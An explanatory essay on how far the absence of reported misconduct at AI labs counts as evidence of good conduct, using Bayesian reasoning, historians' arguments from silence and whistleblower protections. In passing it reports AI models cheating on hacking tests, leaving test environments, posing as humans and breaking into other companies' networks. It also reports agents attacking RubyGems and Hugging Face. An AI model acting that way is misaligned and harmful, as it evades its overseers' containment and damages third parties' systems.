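# Is the absence of reported misconduct at an AI lab evidence of good conduct?

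## What does it mean for a lab to have a clean record?

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. Outsiders see little of what goes on inside, so they judge a lab largely by its public record. That record consists of adverse reports, which are public reports of faults, accidents or bad conduct from journalists, regulators, former employees, the lab itself or anyone else. Some labs have long records of broken promises, concealed accidents and quarrels with staff, while others have almost no adverse reports. A short record may well be evidence of good conduct, but it also depends on the lab's visibility, which is how much outsiders can learn about what happens there. If they can learn nothing, the lab will have a short record however its people behave.

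On 10 July 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman used *AI Lab Watch*, a newsletter and website about how AI labs handle safety, to announce a new page of "integrity incidents" at the leading labs. Commenting on a forum copy of the announcement, *New page: Integrity*, a reader was pleasantly surprised that the section on Google DeepMind was so short and asked how much to read into that. The reader suggested two explanations other than good conduct. Stein-Perlman might have heard more of the local drama because he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, or he might not have tried very hard on Google DeepMind.

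Stein-Perlman thought a lab's clean record could be slight evidence of good conduct. He granted the point about the Bay Area and added that his circle was especially aware of matters at Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, talked more in public and made more commitments. He approved of that, but it gave them more promises to break. He knew of no integrity incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's lab, apart from Musk's personal affairs, and he attributed this to xAI never talking about safety. He warned that "you shouldn't infer that xAI is virtuous or trustworthy" from the lack of incidents. He still gave Google DeepMind credit, "to some small but positive degree", for mostly not having been caught lying or breaking promises.

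He did not address the suggestion that he had searched harder in one place than in another. He did say that he had once meant the page to compare labs, but had given up because he had little confidence in his own overall judgements. The thread also partly shows how such a page grows. The only addition anyone proposed there was to the Anthropic section, about agreements that bar staff from disparaging the company. It relied on a post by Neel Nanda. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists Nanda among Google DeepMind's people.

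Giving Google DeepMind credit for a short section and xAI none for an empty one is consistent if Google DeepMind had made enough public statements and promises for a breach to be noticed, and xAI had not. A lack of reported misconduct is evidence of good conduct only to the extent that it is more likely at a well-run lab than at a badly run one. For a lab that promises nothing, the two chances may be nearly equal.

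Since that exchange, Stein-Perlman has listed the site among his previous work, and Google DeepMind has drawn more criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 British lawmakers accused the lab of "a troubling breach of trust" for releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety report that they believed it had promised at an international summit. The lab had published a six-page document three weeks after the release. A former researcher's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, criticises Google's dealings with the military, and in 2026 the public learned of test breaches that Google had not disclosed.

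### The labs

OpenAI, in San Francisco, is a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit foundation, and ChatGPT has made it a household name. Anthropic, in the same city, went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both get steady press attention, and Forlini (2026), in *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, called them "no strangers to controversy". Google DeepMind developed in London and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, whose Gemini models have more than 950 million monthly users, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Meta, the listed Californian company that owns Facebook, builds its models in-house, so its AI work competes for attention with complaints about its social network. Musk founded xAI in the Bay Area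 in 2023, and his fame draws much of the coverage that might otherwise go to the lab. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and has little contact with the circles where English-speaking researchers share news. Mistral, a private company in Paris, is the main European lab and has a much smaller public than the American ones.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Demis Hassabis stepped back from running Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026. Day-to-day control went to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved to Mountain View, in the Bay Area, within the past year. If distance from the Bay Area helped keep the lab's section short when Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024, that effect should fade.

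Someone in the Bay Area, living near a lab, may hear more about it but be slower to say it openly. In *Akash's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Akash reported getting better at criticising labs after spending more time with people in London and Washington, who had looser ties to the labs. Akash allowed that someone who made the opposite move might feel the same.

A lab that publishes little loses marks in an index of safety practices but looks cleaner on a list of misdeeds such as Stein-Perlman's. Neither result settles whether its people are honest. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ranked Anthropic first, partly for "relatively strong transparency", ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges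 even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing marks. xAI's failing grade doesn't prove misconduct, but it does show that the blank Stein-Perlman found there in 2024 was weak evidence of care.

According to Axios, the same index found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. A lab that drops a promise may be betraying people's trust, but it also can't break that promise later.

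### Misconduct and incidents

Stein-Perlman collected cases of misconduct by people at AI labs: deception, broken commitments, retaliation against staff or concealment of harm. An incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, whether or not anyone behaved badly. Misconduct can also occur without an incident.

OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team appears to be a case of misconduct in which no AI system did anything wrong. In 2023 the company publicly promised 20% of the computing power it then had to the team, which was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Within a year of the announcement the team no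 longer existed. If those sources were right, OpenAI broke its promise, and outsiders could tell because the promise was public and gave a specific figure. A lab that had promised no computing power could have refused the same requests without breaking its word.

The incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 were different. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers disclosed that some models had tried to cheat on tests of their hacking ability, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The models left the test environment and broke into other companies' networks, using hacking skills and tricks such as posing as humans. Critics attacked the labs' security practices, and carelessness is a fault, but this could happen without anyone at a lab lying or breaking a promise.

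Concealment can turn an incident into misconduct, as it did at the driverless-car company Cruise. In October 2023, a human-driven vehicle in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car failed to detect her underneath it and then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise then sent the federal road-safety regulator a written report that left out the dragging. Its employees had tried to show the regulator a video that morning, but the crucial part did not play. They handed over a copy the same day, but the company did not correct that report or a later one, submitted ten days after the crash. Cruise was criminally charged over the false record, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, and agreed in November 2024 to pay a $500,000 fine. Although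 the regulator had the video, Cruise had still concealed the dragging by omitting it from a report the law required.

AI labs now have comparable duties. According to the evaluation group METR's guide to AI regulation, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A lab that hides such an incident may therefore break the law as well as mislead the public.

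Concealment requires that somebody knew. In September 2026, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. Willison (2026), in *Simon Willison's Weblog*, relayed their finding that the attack had not been disclosed. If people at OpenAI knew in May and kept quiet about harm, that was misconduct, but if nobody there had noticed, it was an incident and a failure of monitoring. The public cannot tell which happened from the four months of silence, because it would have heard nothing in either case.

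### From act to record

For misconduct to count against a lab in a reader's mind, it has to happen, someone inside the lab has to notice it, word of it has to get out, someone has to publish it, and the reader has to see the report.

Problems at a lab can go unnoticed. Staff who run a test may not follow every step a model takes, so they may miss an incident while it happens. The person responsible for misconduct usually knows about it, so what matters is whether anyone who would object also finds out. The Superalignment team was well placed to find out, because its own requests were repeatedly refused.

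Unless outsiders can discover a problem at a lab themselves, it becomes public only if someone talks or the lab publishes it. Agreements not to disparage an employer discourage people from talking. Outsiders can discover some incidents, such as an attack on someone else's servers, because the attack leaves traces there. A broken internal promise leaves no such traces, so the public relies more on insiders to learn about misconduct than about incidents.

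A report is then published only if an editor, an official or a blogger thinks the story is worth the trouble, which seems more likely for a famous company than for an obscure one. Even a published report may never reach any given person. Stein-Perlman tried to address this last problem by gathering already public information on one page. The reader who worried about uneven effort was concerned that the page might miss reports about one lab more often than about another.

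Small losses at each step of such a chain add up quickly. Suppose 20 acts of misconduct occur at each of two labs over the same period. At each later step, 70% of the remaining acts get through at Lab A and 50% at Lab B.

| Acts remaining, on average | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| The act takes place | 20 | 20 |
| Someone inside notices | 14 | 10 |
| Word leaves the lab | 9.8 | 5 |
| Someone publishes it | 6.9 | 2.5 |
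| The reader comes across it | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Labs A and B behaved identically, but the reader knows of about five misdeeds at Lab A and one at Lab B. If each act becomes known independently of the others, the chance that the reader knows of no misdeeds is more than one in four for Lab B and less than one in a hundred for Lab A. The detection probability, which is the chance that an act becomes public within the period, is 34% at Lab A and 12.5% at Lab B. Whether the reader then learns of a published act depends on the reader, not the lab.

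The result is also sensitive to small changes. If Lab A's figure were 60% instead of 70%, a difference no outsider could detect, the reader would know of fewer than three misdeeds instead of five.

In practice, reports of misconduct are not independent. One resignation can bring out several old grievances, and a reporter who has found one source at a lab finds the next more easily. For the same average number of reports, this clustering makes a blank record more likely than the table suggests. Serious misconduct is probably more likely than minor misconduct to get through the steps, so a blank record should reassure us more about disasters than about small deceits. Some reports are false or exaggerated, which lengthens the records of the most discussed labs. Nobody has measured any of these shares for a real AI lab.

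## When does silence count as evidence?

"Silence" here means the absence of adverse reports about a lab over a stated period, such as the past two years. How much it should raise confidence in the lab depends on how likely a report was in the first place. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this relationship exact.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A reader starts with a prior, the probability they gave to good conduct before looking at the record. A prior of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and a prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The reader then estimates how probable the evidence would be if the lab were well run, and how probable if it were badly run. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives the new odds.

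Let r_G be the chance that at least one adverse report appears about a well-run lab during the period, and r_B the same chance for a badly run lab. Either a report appears or none does, so the chance of silence is 1 − r_G at the well-run lab and 1 − r_B at the badly run one. It follows that:

likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − r_G) / (1 − r_B)

In this example, a reader thinks good and bad conduct are equally likely. We also assume for now that nobody ever publishes an adverse report about a well-run lab, so r_G is zero.

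| Chance of a report if the lab is badly run (r_B) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of good conduct after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% |

In the first row, the lab's conduct is so well hidden that bad management would be reported only one time in twenty, so the reader learns almost nothing from the absence of reports. In the last row, a badly run lab would very probably have been in the news, so the absence of reports is strong evidence that the lab is well run. The prior matters too. A reader who starts with a 20% probability that the lab is well run and takes r_B to be 0.5 ends at 33%, and still thinks the lab is probably badly run.

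Well-run labs also have accidents and face false accusations, so setting r_G, the probability that such a lab draws reports, to zero overstates how strongly silence supports good conduct. Silence is evidence of good conduct whenever r_B, the same probability for a badly run lab, is greater than r_G. If the two are equal, silence is not evidence either way. If r_G is greater, perhaps because well-run labs publish their own faults, silence counts against the lab.

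The same gap between r_B and r_G can make silence weaker or stronger evidence of good conduct. If the chance of a report is 5% for a good lab and 15% for a bad one, silence raises a 50% prior probability that the lab is good to only 53%. If the chances are 80% and 90%, also ten points apart, silence raises it to 67%, because a good lab is then twice as likely as a bad one to have no reports.

### Absence of evidence

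This seems to contradict the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary during the Iraq war, used the saying against critics who pointed to the lack of evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013), the philosophers Pedersen and Kallestrup were inclined to think that Rumsfeld was not entitled to use it.

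Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, argued the opposite of the saying in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007). The post begins with a story from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese-Americans. A questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and took it to mean that a fifth column, a secret organisation working for the enemy, was waiting to act.

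Although a fifth column might hold back, sabotage is even less likely if there is no fifth column at all, so the absence of sabotage should have made Warren less worried. Yudkowsky explains that the probability someone holds before looking is an average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one of two results would raise the probability, the other must lower it. He calls this principle conservation of expected evidence.

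Suppose a lab is equally likely to have behaved well or badly, and the chance of a report is 10% if it behaved well (r_G = 0.1) and 50% if it behaved badly (r_B = 0.5). There is then a 70% chance of silence, which would raise the probability of good conduct from 50% to 64%, and a 30% chance of a report, which would lower it to 17%. Weighted by their chances, the 14-point rise and the 33-point fall cancel out. So anyone who would think much worse of a lab after a report has to think at least slightly better of it when there is none.

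Warren's reasoning has a more defensible version. Suppose three possibilities were equally likely: an organised fifth column waiting to make one large attack, scattered sympathisers who would commit small acts of sabotage straight away, and no saboteurs. A winter without sabotage nearly rules out the scattered sympathisers, so the probabilities of the other two each rise from a third to about a half. Warren could fairly have said that any saboteurs were probably organised, but the probability that there were any would still have fallen from two thirds to about a half.

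Labs that misbehave also differ in how well they hide it. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be honest, to misbehave carelessly, or to misbehave and cover its tracks well, and that the chance of silence is 95% if it is honest, 10% if it is careless and 90% if it conceals well. After a silent period, the probability that the lab is honest rises from 33% to 49%, but the probability that it is a skilled concealer also rises, from 33% to 46%. Silence is therefore good evidence against careless misconduct but hardly any evidence against well-concealed misconduct. A single figure for r_B hides this difference because it averages over both kinds.

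The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is right if it means that absence isn't proof. Misconduct doesn't always produce reports, so a lack of reports doesn't prove that there was no misconduct. The saying is also nearly right when the evidence was never likely to turn up. Yudkowsky gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that the lack of a particular one is very weak evidence that the creature didn't exist. In a 2009 paper on the saying, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished whether an absence is evidence from how strong that evidence is. Failing to find a fossil intermediate between two living species can be evidence against their having a common ancestor, even if it is very weak evidence.

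"No evidence" can mean that people looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, a forum post, illustrates the difference with Bigfoot. Only a failed search is evidence against Bigfoot's existence. A lab's clean record can likewise come from an inspection that found nothing or from no inspection at all, and a list of reported misconduct doesn't show which.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

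Nobody has values of r_B for the real labs, so in practice a reader has to ask whether news of misconduct would have reached them. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who has studied the reasoning "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now", called it the "no news shortcut" in the Illinois Times. Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can be confident that it is standing. But a friend of Goldberg's used the shortcut to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply in two decades. Poverty had fallen that much, but the news had mostly ignored the change.

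*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, a later paper on journalism, lays out five conditions that Goldberg sets for treating silence as evidence. There must be a source disposed to report on the kind of matter in question. That source must reliably uncover and publish such matters, and it must have had enough time to do so. The person making the inference must not have come across a report, and must be in a position where they would have come across one if it existed.

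Reporters and officials watch every large lab, but the first condition has to hold for the particular kind of fact in question. Financial journalists follow Anthropic's share price, and California officials now receive reports of critical safety incidents. It is harder to name anyone outside a lab whose job is to check whether its managers kept a promise to their own researchers.

How reliable coverage is also depends on the subject. The same paper gives the example of Jim, a white industrial worker in 1980s Detroit, who hears a colleague say that the police keep stopping black drivers for no legitimate reason. Jim doesn't believe it, because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. The colleague is right, and racial injustice has kept the story from Jim. The paper contrasts Jim with a man who infers that the Yankees baseball team hasn't moved to Connecticut from the fact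 that the *New York Times* hasn't reported a move. His inference is sound, because newspapers cover baseball thoroughly. Similarly, an outlet that would be sure to report a lab's stock market flotation might easily miss retaliation against a junior researcher there.

The time condition failed in the RubyGems case. A report was on its way, but anyone who inferred from silence in July 2026, two months after the attack, that nothing of the kind had happened would have been wrong. Suppose that a badly run lab has an 80% chance of drawing a report eventually but only a 20% chance within four months, and that a well-run lab has no chance of drawing one (r_G is zero). Permanent silence would then raise a 50% prior that the lab is well run to 83%, while four months of silence would raise it only to 56%.

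The last two conditions concern the reader. In the Illinois Times, Goldberg mentions research by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on people whose preferred news source covers some subjects and skips others. A devoted Fox News viewer may dismiss sound reports on climate change because Fox hasn't carried them. Similarly, someone who follows AI only through English-language forums might see no reports of misconduct at DeepSeek because a story that broke in Hangzhou never reached those forums.

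For silence to count as evidence, news must also spread between sources. In a note, Pedersen and Kallestrup take up the philosopher Axel Gelfert's point that national news agencies often rely on global ones, which rely on their reporters in the field, so evidence has to spread beyond whoever first finds it. If a researcher tells only one friend about a lab's broken promise, the fact has left the lab but has not yet reached a source that would report it.

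According to *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, Goldberg holds that the belief is justified only if the person is also sensitive to whether social conditions make good coverage likely. Someone who concluded from xAI's blank section in 2024 that its people were honest might have been right, but only by luck if they had no idea who was checking.

### The historians' version

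Historians have long argued about the same inference, because they often have to decide whether a surviving text's silence about an event means it didn't happen. Pliny the Younger's letters describe the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 in detail but don't mention that it destroyed Pompeii, so even a detailed account can leave out a major event.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew worked out when arguments from silence succeed. His method, which Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, multiplies three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it if they noticed it, and that the record, if made, would have survived and become known to historians. The product is roughly the chance that historians would have evidence of the event if it had happened.

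An argument from silence assumes that an author would have noticed the event and written it down, and that the text would have survived. If each of these three steps has a probability of 90%, the product is 73%, and silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each has a probability of 67%, the product is only 30%, and silence raises the probability from 50% to just under 60%. A historian who thinks each step probably happened therefore has a weak argument, even though every step sounds convincing. This is the main reason to distrust arguments from silence in general, because they need near-certainty at each step and historians rarely have it. Milstead also cites the earlier writer John Lange, who thought that nobody could measure these probabilities and that historians would have to keep relying on hunches.

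McGrew's three questions correspond to the steps by which misconduct at a lab becomes public. At the imaginary Labs A and B, the detection probabilities were 34% and 12.5%. If there is an even chance that a particular act of misconduct took place, silence raises the probability that it didn't from 50% to 60% at Lab A and to 53% at Lab B.

A badly run lab, however, will probably misbehave more than once. If each of 20 acts had an independent 12.5% chance of becoming public, at least one would do so 93% of the time. Silence would then be strong evidence against such a pattern even at Lab B, raising the probability that there was none from 50% to about 94%. But the chances may not be independent. If a single non-disparagement agreement determines whether anybody there talks at all, 20 acts are hardly more likely than one to produce a report, and the probability falls back towards 53%. So relying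 on a long silence requires some reason to think that the lab's secrets could have come out by different routes.

Silence is weaker evidence when it is second-hand. Milstead applies McGrew's method to an argument by Walter Cassels, a Victorian critic of Christianity. Cassels noted that the church historian Eusebius never said that Papias, a second-century bishop, had mentioned the Gospels of Luke and John. He inferred that Papias didn't know them, and that they either did not yet exist or had no authority. J. B. Lightfoot, who replied to Cassels, saw that the argument relied on two silences, Papias's and Eusebius's. For a mention to reach us, Papias had to notice the Gospels and write about them, and his text had to survive. Eusebius then had to notice what Papias wrote and record it in a text that also survived. Each of these six steps needs a probability of 95% for the argument to be as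 strong as one with three steps at 90%. At 60% each, the argument raises a prior of 50% only to about 51%.

People make the same double inference about labs when they conclude that employees saw nothing wrong because newspapers haven't quoted any unhappy ones. An employee might have seen misconduct and kept quiet, or spoken to a reporter who never published the story.

### How people reason from absent evidence

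People's everyday judgements follow some of this logic. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give the example of an office picnic whose organiser says that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. How much this implies depends on how many people have replied to the invitation. It means nothing if nobody has replied yet, but if everyone has, Smith is coming.

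Hahn and colleagues tested whether people consider how complete a record is when they judge arguments based on it. They gave 72 Cardiff University undergraduates short arguments based on a library catalogue, a train timetable, a patient's hospital notes and newspaper archives. The newspaper arguments were about a secret treaty between two countries. Each argument had four versions. Something either appeared in the record or didn't, and the conclusion was either that it existed or that it didn't. Each student saw one version for each record and rated how convincing it was.

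The students found arguments from what a record left out less convincing than arguments from what it stated, but they still gave omissions some weight. Overall, they drew firmer conclusions from the train timetable than from the newspapers, which makes sense because a timetable is meant to list every stop, while nobody expects newspapers to list every secret treaty. The order of the four versions also changed from one record to another, so the students weren't simply lowering their confidence by a fixed amount when evidence was missing. A lab's public record is much more like the newspaper archive than the timetable.

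The experiment shows that people consider what kind of record they have, but it doesn't show that they can tell how complete an unfamiliar record is. Most students know what a timetable is for, while few readers know how many reporters have sources at Mistral.

Silence can also be a refusal to answer a question, which calls for a different inference. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked British participants to judge a case of workplace misconduct. Keith says nothing when asked whether his colleague Carl has done something wrong, such as embezzling money or leaking documents. The descriptions varied in whether Keith was Carl's friend or enemy, whether he worked with Carl daily or rarely saw him, and whether the question came at an official enquiry or a company party. A programming error removed some participants partway through, but the study still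 collected 939 ratings from 185 people.

Participants were more confident of Carl's guilt when Keith, who stayed silent, was Carl's friend than when he was Carl's enemy. That fits the idea that a friend would have defended Carl if he honestly could, while an enemy would have accused him. As Young and colleagues had predicted, a friend's silence was stronger evidence of guilt to participants when Keith knew Carl's work well and when the setting was official. Contrary to their prediction, an enemy's silence did more to clear Carl when Keith hardly knew him or was at a party. They suspected that participants expected even an enemy to hold back out of loyalty to a fellow employee, but they had not found a version of their model that reproduced the result.

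Whether silence about a lab counts as evidence depends on who had a motive to speak. If a lab could easily deny an accusation but doesn't, that is some evidence against it, unless lawyers have told it to say nothing. An employee's silence is harder to interpret if loyalty alone could explain it.

### Who chose the evidence?

The calculations so far assume that nobody has selected the evidence the reader sees. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, another post from 2007, Yudkowsky considers a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer truthfully reports only the signs in the box's favour. A buyer who treats them like signs found by chance will be too confident. The buyer should also ask how likely the arguer would have been to find equally encouraging signs on an empty box.

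The difference can be large. Suppose a lab's conduct falls into ten areas, such as its treatment of staff, its promises about safety and its dealings with regulators. In each area, independently, a badly run lab has a 50% chance of an adverse report and a well-run lab has a 10% chance. An admirer of the lab truthfully names three areas with no adverse reports to a reader who initially thinks the lab is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

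The same statement from the admirer supports different conclusions depending on how the three areas were chosen. If the reader had chosen them beforehand, the statement would raise the probability of good conduct to 85%. If the admirer searched all ten areas and would have named any three clean ones, the probability rises only to 51%, because even a badly run lab has at least three clean areas about 95% of the time. If the admirer would have named every clean area, the reader can infer that the other seven had adverse reports, and the probability of good conduct falls below one in ten thousand.

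Evidence can be filtered without anyone intending it. Living in the Bay Area was enough to filter what Stein-Perlman heard, so a reader of his page has to estimate, for each lab, the chance that he would have heard of misconduct. Suppose the chance were 95% for a badly run OpenAI and 30% for a badly run Mistral, and that no reports ever appeared about a well-run lab. If the reader started with a 50% probability that each lab was well run, silence about both would raise it to 95% for OpenAI and 59% for Mistral.

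## What do insiders and community gossip bring to light, and about which labs?

Whether Stein-Perlman hears of misconduct at a lab depends mostly on whether someone who works there will talk. An employee may speak openly to a reporter, regulator or court, or tell friends, who pass the story on as gossip.

Employees who see misconduct have a lot to lose by reporting it. Their contracts usually forbid them to share confidential information, and they may not know whether a worry counts as confidential. Much of the pay at a private lab is equity, which staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, so the employer keeps some power over people who have left. Foreign staff may also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or leave. Only a few labs build the most advanced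 models, and a researcher who has accused one may wonder whether the others will hire them.

Reporting a problem to executives may also achieve nothing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October 2026. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. The lawmakers had questioned OpenAI about its security before, and they complained that its 31 August reply had left out the warnings.

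### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems grew more powerful. He wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. He later said the equity was about 85% of his family's wealth.

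On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper explained in Vox what Kokotajlo had refused to sign. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to disparage the company or reveal the promise itself. Anyone who refused, or who later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. For many it was worth millions of dollars.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back, some signed by Altman. He may have signed without reading them closely. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

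That June, 13 people signed a public letter asking labs to let staff warn the public about risks. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names.

At the end of June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had also asked staff to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Within days Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some past severance agreements had included such terms and said the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Neel Nanda, who had signed one on leaving Anthropic, asked whether other criticism was still prohibited, and later reported that the company had released him from the whole agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic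 publicly gave up these clauses in severance agreements that July.

So OpenAI had partly bought the earlier silence of its former employees. Suppose ten of them would know of any misconduct, and each independently has a 10% chance of speaking out about it. If there was misconduct, there is a 65% chance that at least one speaks, so silence should raise an outsider's confidence that there was none from 50% to 74%. If an agreement cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 18%, and silence should raise that confidence only to 55%. Because the agreement was itself secret, outsiders in 2023 could not have known to use the lower figure, and anyone who assumed that former staff were free to talk would have been much too reassured by their silence.

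Silence from the same people has been stronger evidence of good conduct since May 2024, but they still have reasons to keep quiet. They owe OpenAI confidentiality, and those who kept their equity would lose money if a scandal hurt the company.

### Policies and legal protection in 2026

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign with other organisations to get the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was the only one of the six targeted companies that had already published its policy, and it did so only after the row over its exit agreements. Anthropic has since published one too.

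The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index compares each company's policy with 29 standards, drawn mostly from international guidelines, and scores it out of ten. The index also lists known leaks and disputes with staff up to early June.

| Lab | What the public can read | Score | Recent disputes or leaks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | None |
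| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 | Several, including an engineer's claim of unfair dismissal after protesting against military work |
| OpenAI | A policy on raising concerns | 5.4 | The dismissal of an executive |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 | A legal fight with a former director over her memoir |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | A leak about staff asked to film their faces to train a model |
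| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | 0.5 | None |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | 0.0 | None |

The Institute gave no points where it had no information, so DeepSeek scored zero because the Institute found no policy, not because it found a bad one. Google's score relies heavily on the company's own survey answers, which the Institute could not verify.

The last column is empty for both Anthropic, which has the best score, and DeepSeek, which has the worst. Staff at a lab may have no disputes because managers treat them well, or because nobody dares to start one. Anthropic's policy makes good treatment a somewhat more plausible explanation there, but outsiders have almost no information for judging which explanation is right at DeepSeek.

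The average scores don't show some differences that would matter to someone deciding whether to speak. Anthropic got full marks for letting staff report anonymously and correspond with the investigator, while OpenAI and Google got no marks. Google got full marks for protecting staff who go to the press when other channels fail or danger is imminent. OpenAI got half marks for this, and Anthropic and Meta got no marks. No company earned a point for checking, in the year after an investigation, whether the person who reported the problem had suffered for it.

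Meta also scored zero on whether its non-disparagement agreements exempt safety reports, and it still enforces those agreements. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

The law gives some staff more protection than their employer's policy does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids labs to retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Illinois has passed similar protections, which take effect in 2027. The Californian protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical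 safety incidents, so they may not cover an engineer who discovers a problem by chance. They may also not cover reports of many broken promises. If a member of the Superalignment team had reported that OpenAI was withholding the computing power it had promised, SB 53 would probably not have applied, because a shortage of chips is not in itself a catastrophic risk.

In Britain, where many Google DeepMind staff work, an employer cannot use a contract to stop a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects, though the worker may have to go to a tribunal to enforce that right. The European Union protects workers who report breaches of certain EU laws. The AI Act was due to become one of those laws in August 2026, which matters most for Mistral.

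### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three research and safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently.

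OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the details. According to Constantin, it reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had examined the breach with METR.

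Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said the company was still writing the rules for the investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni, they said, had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to the letter, Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

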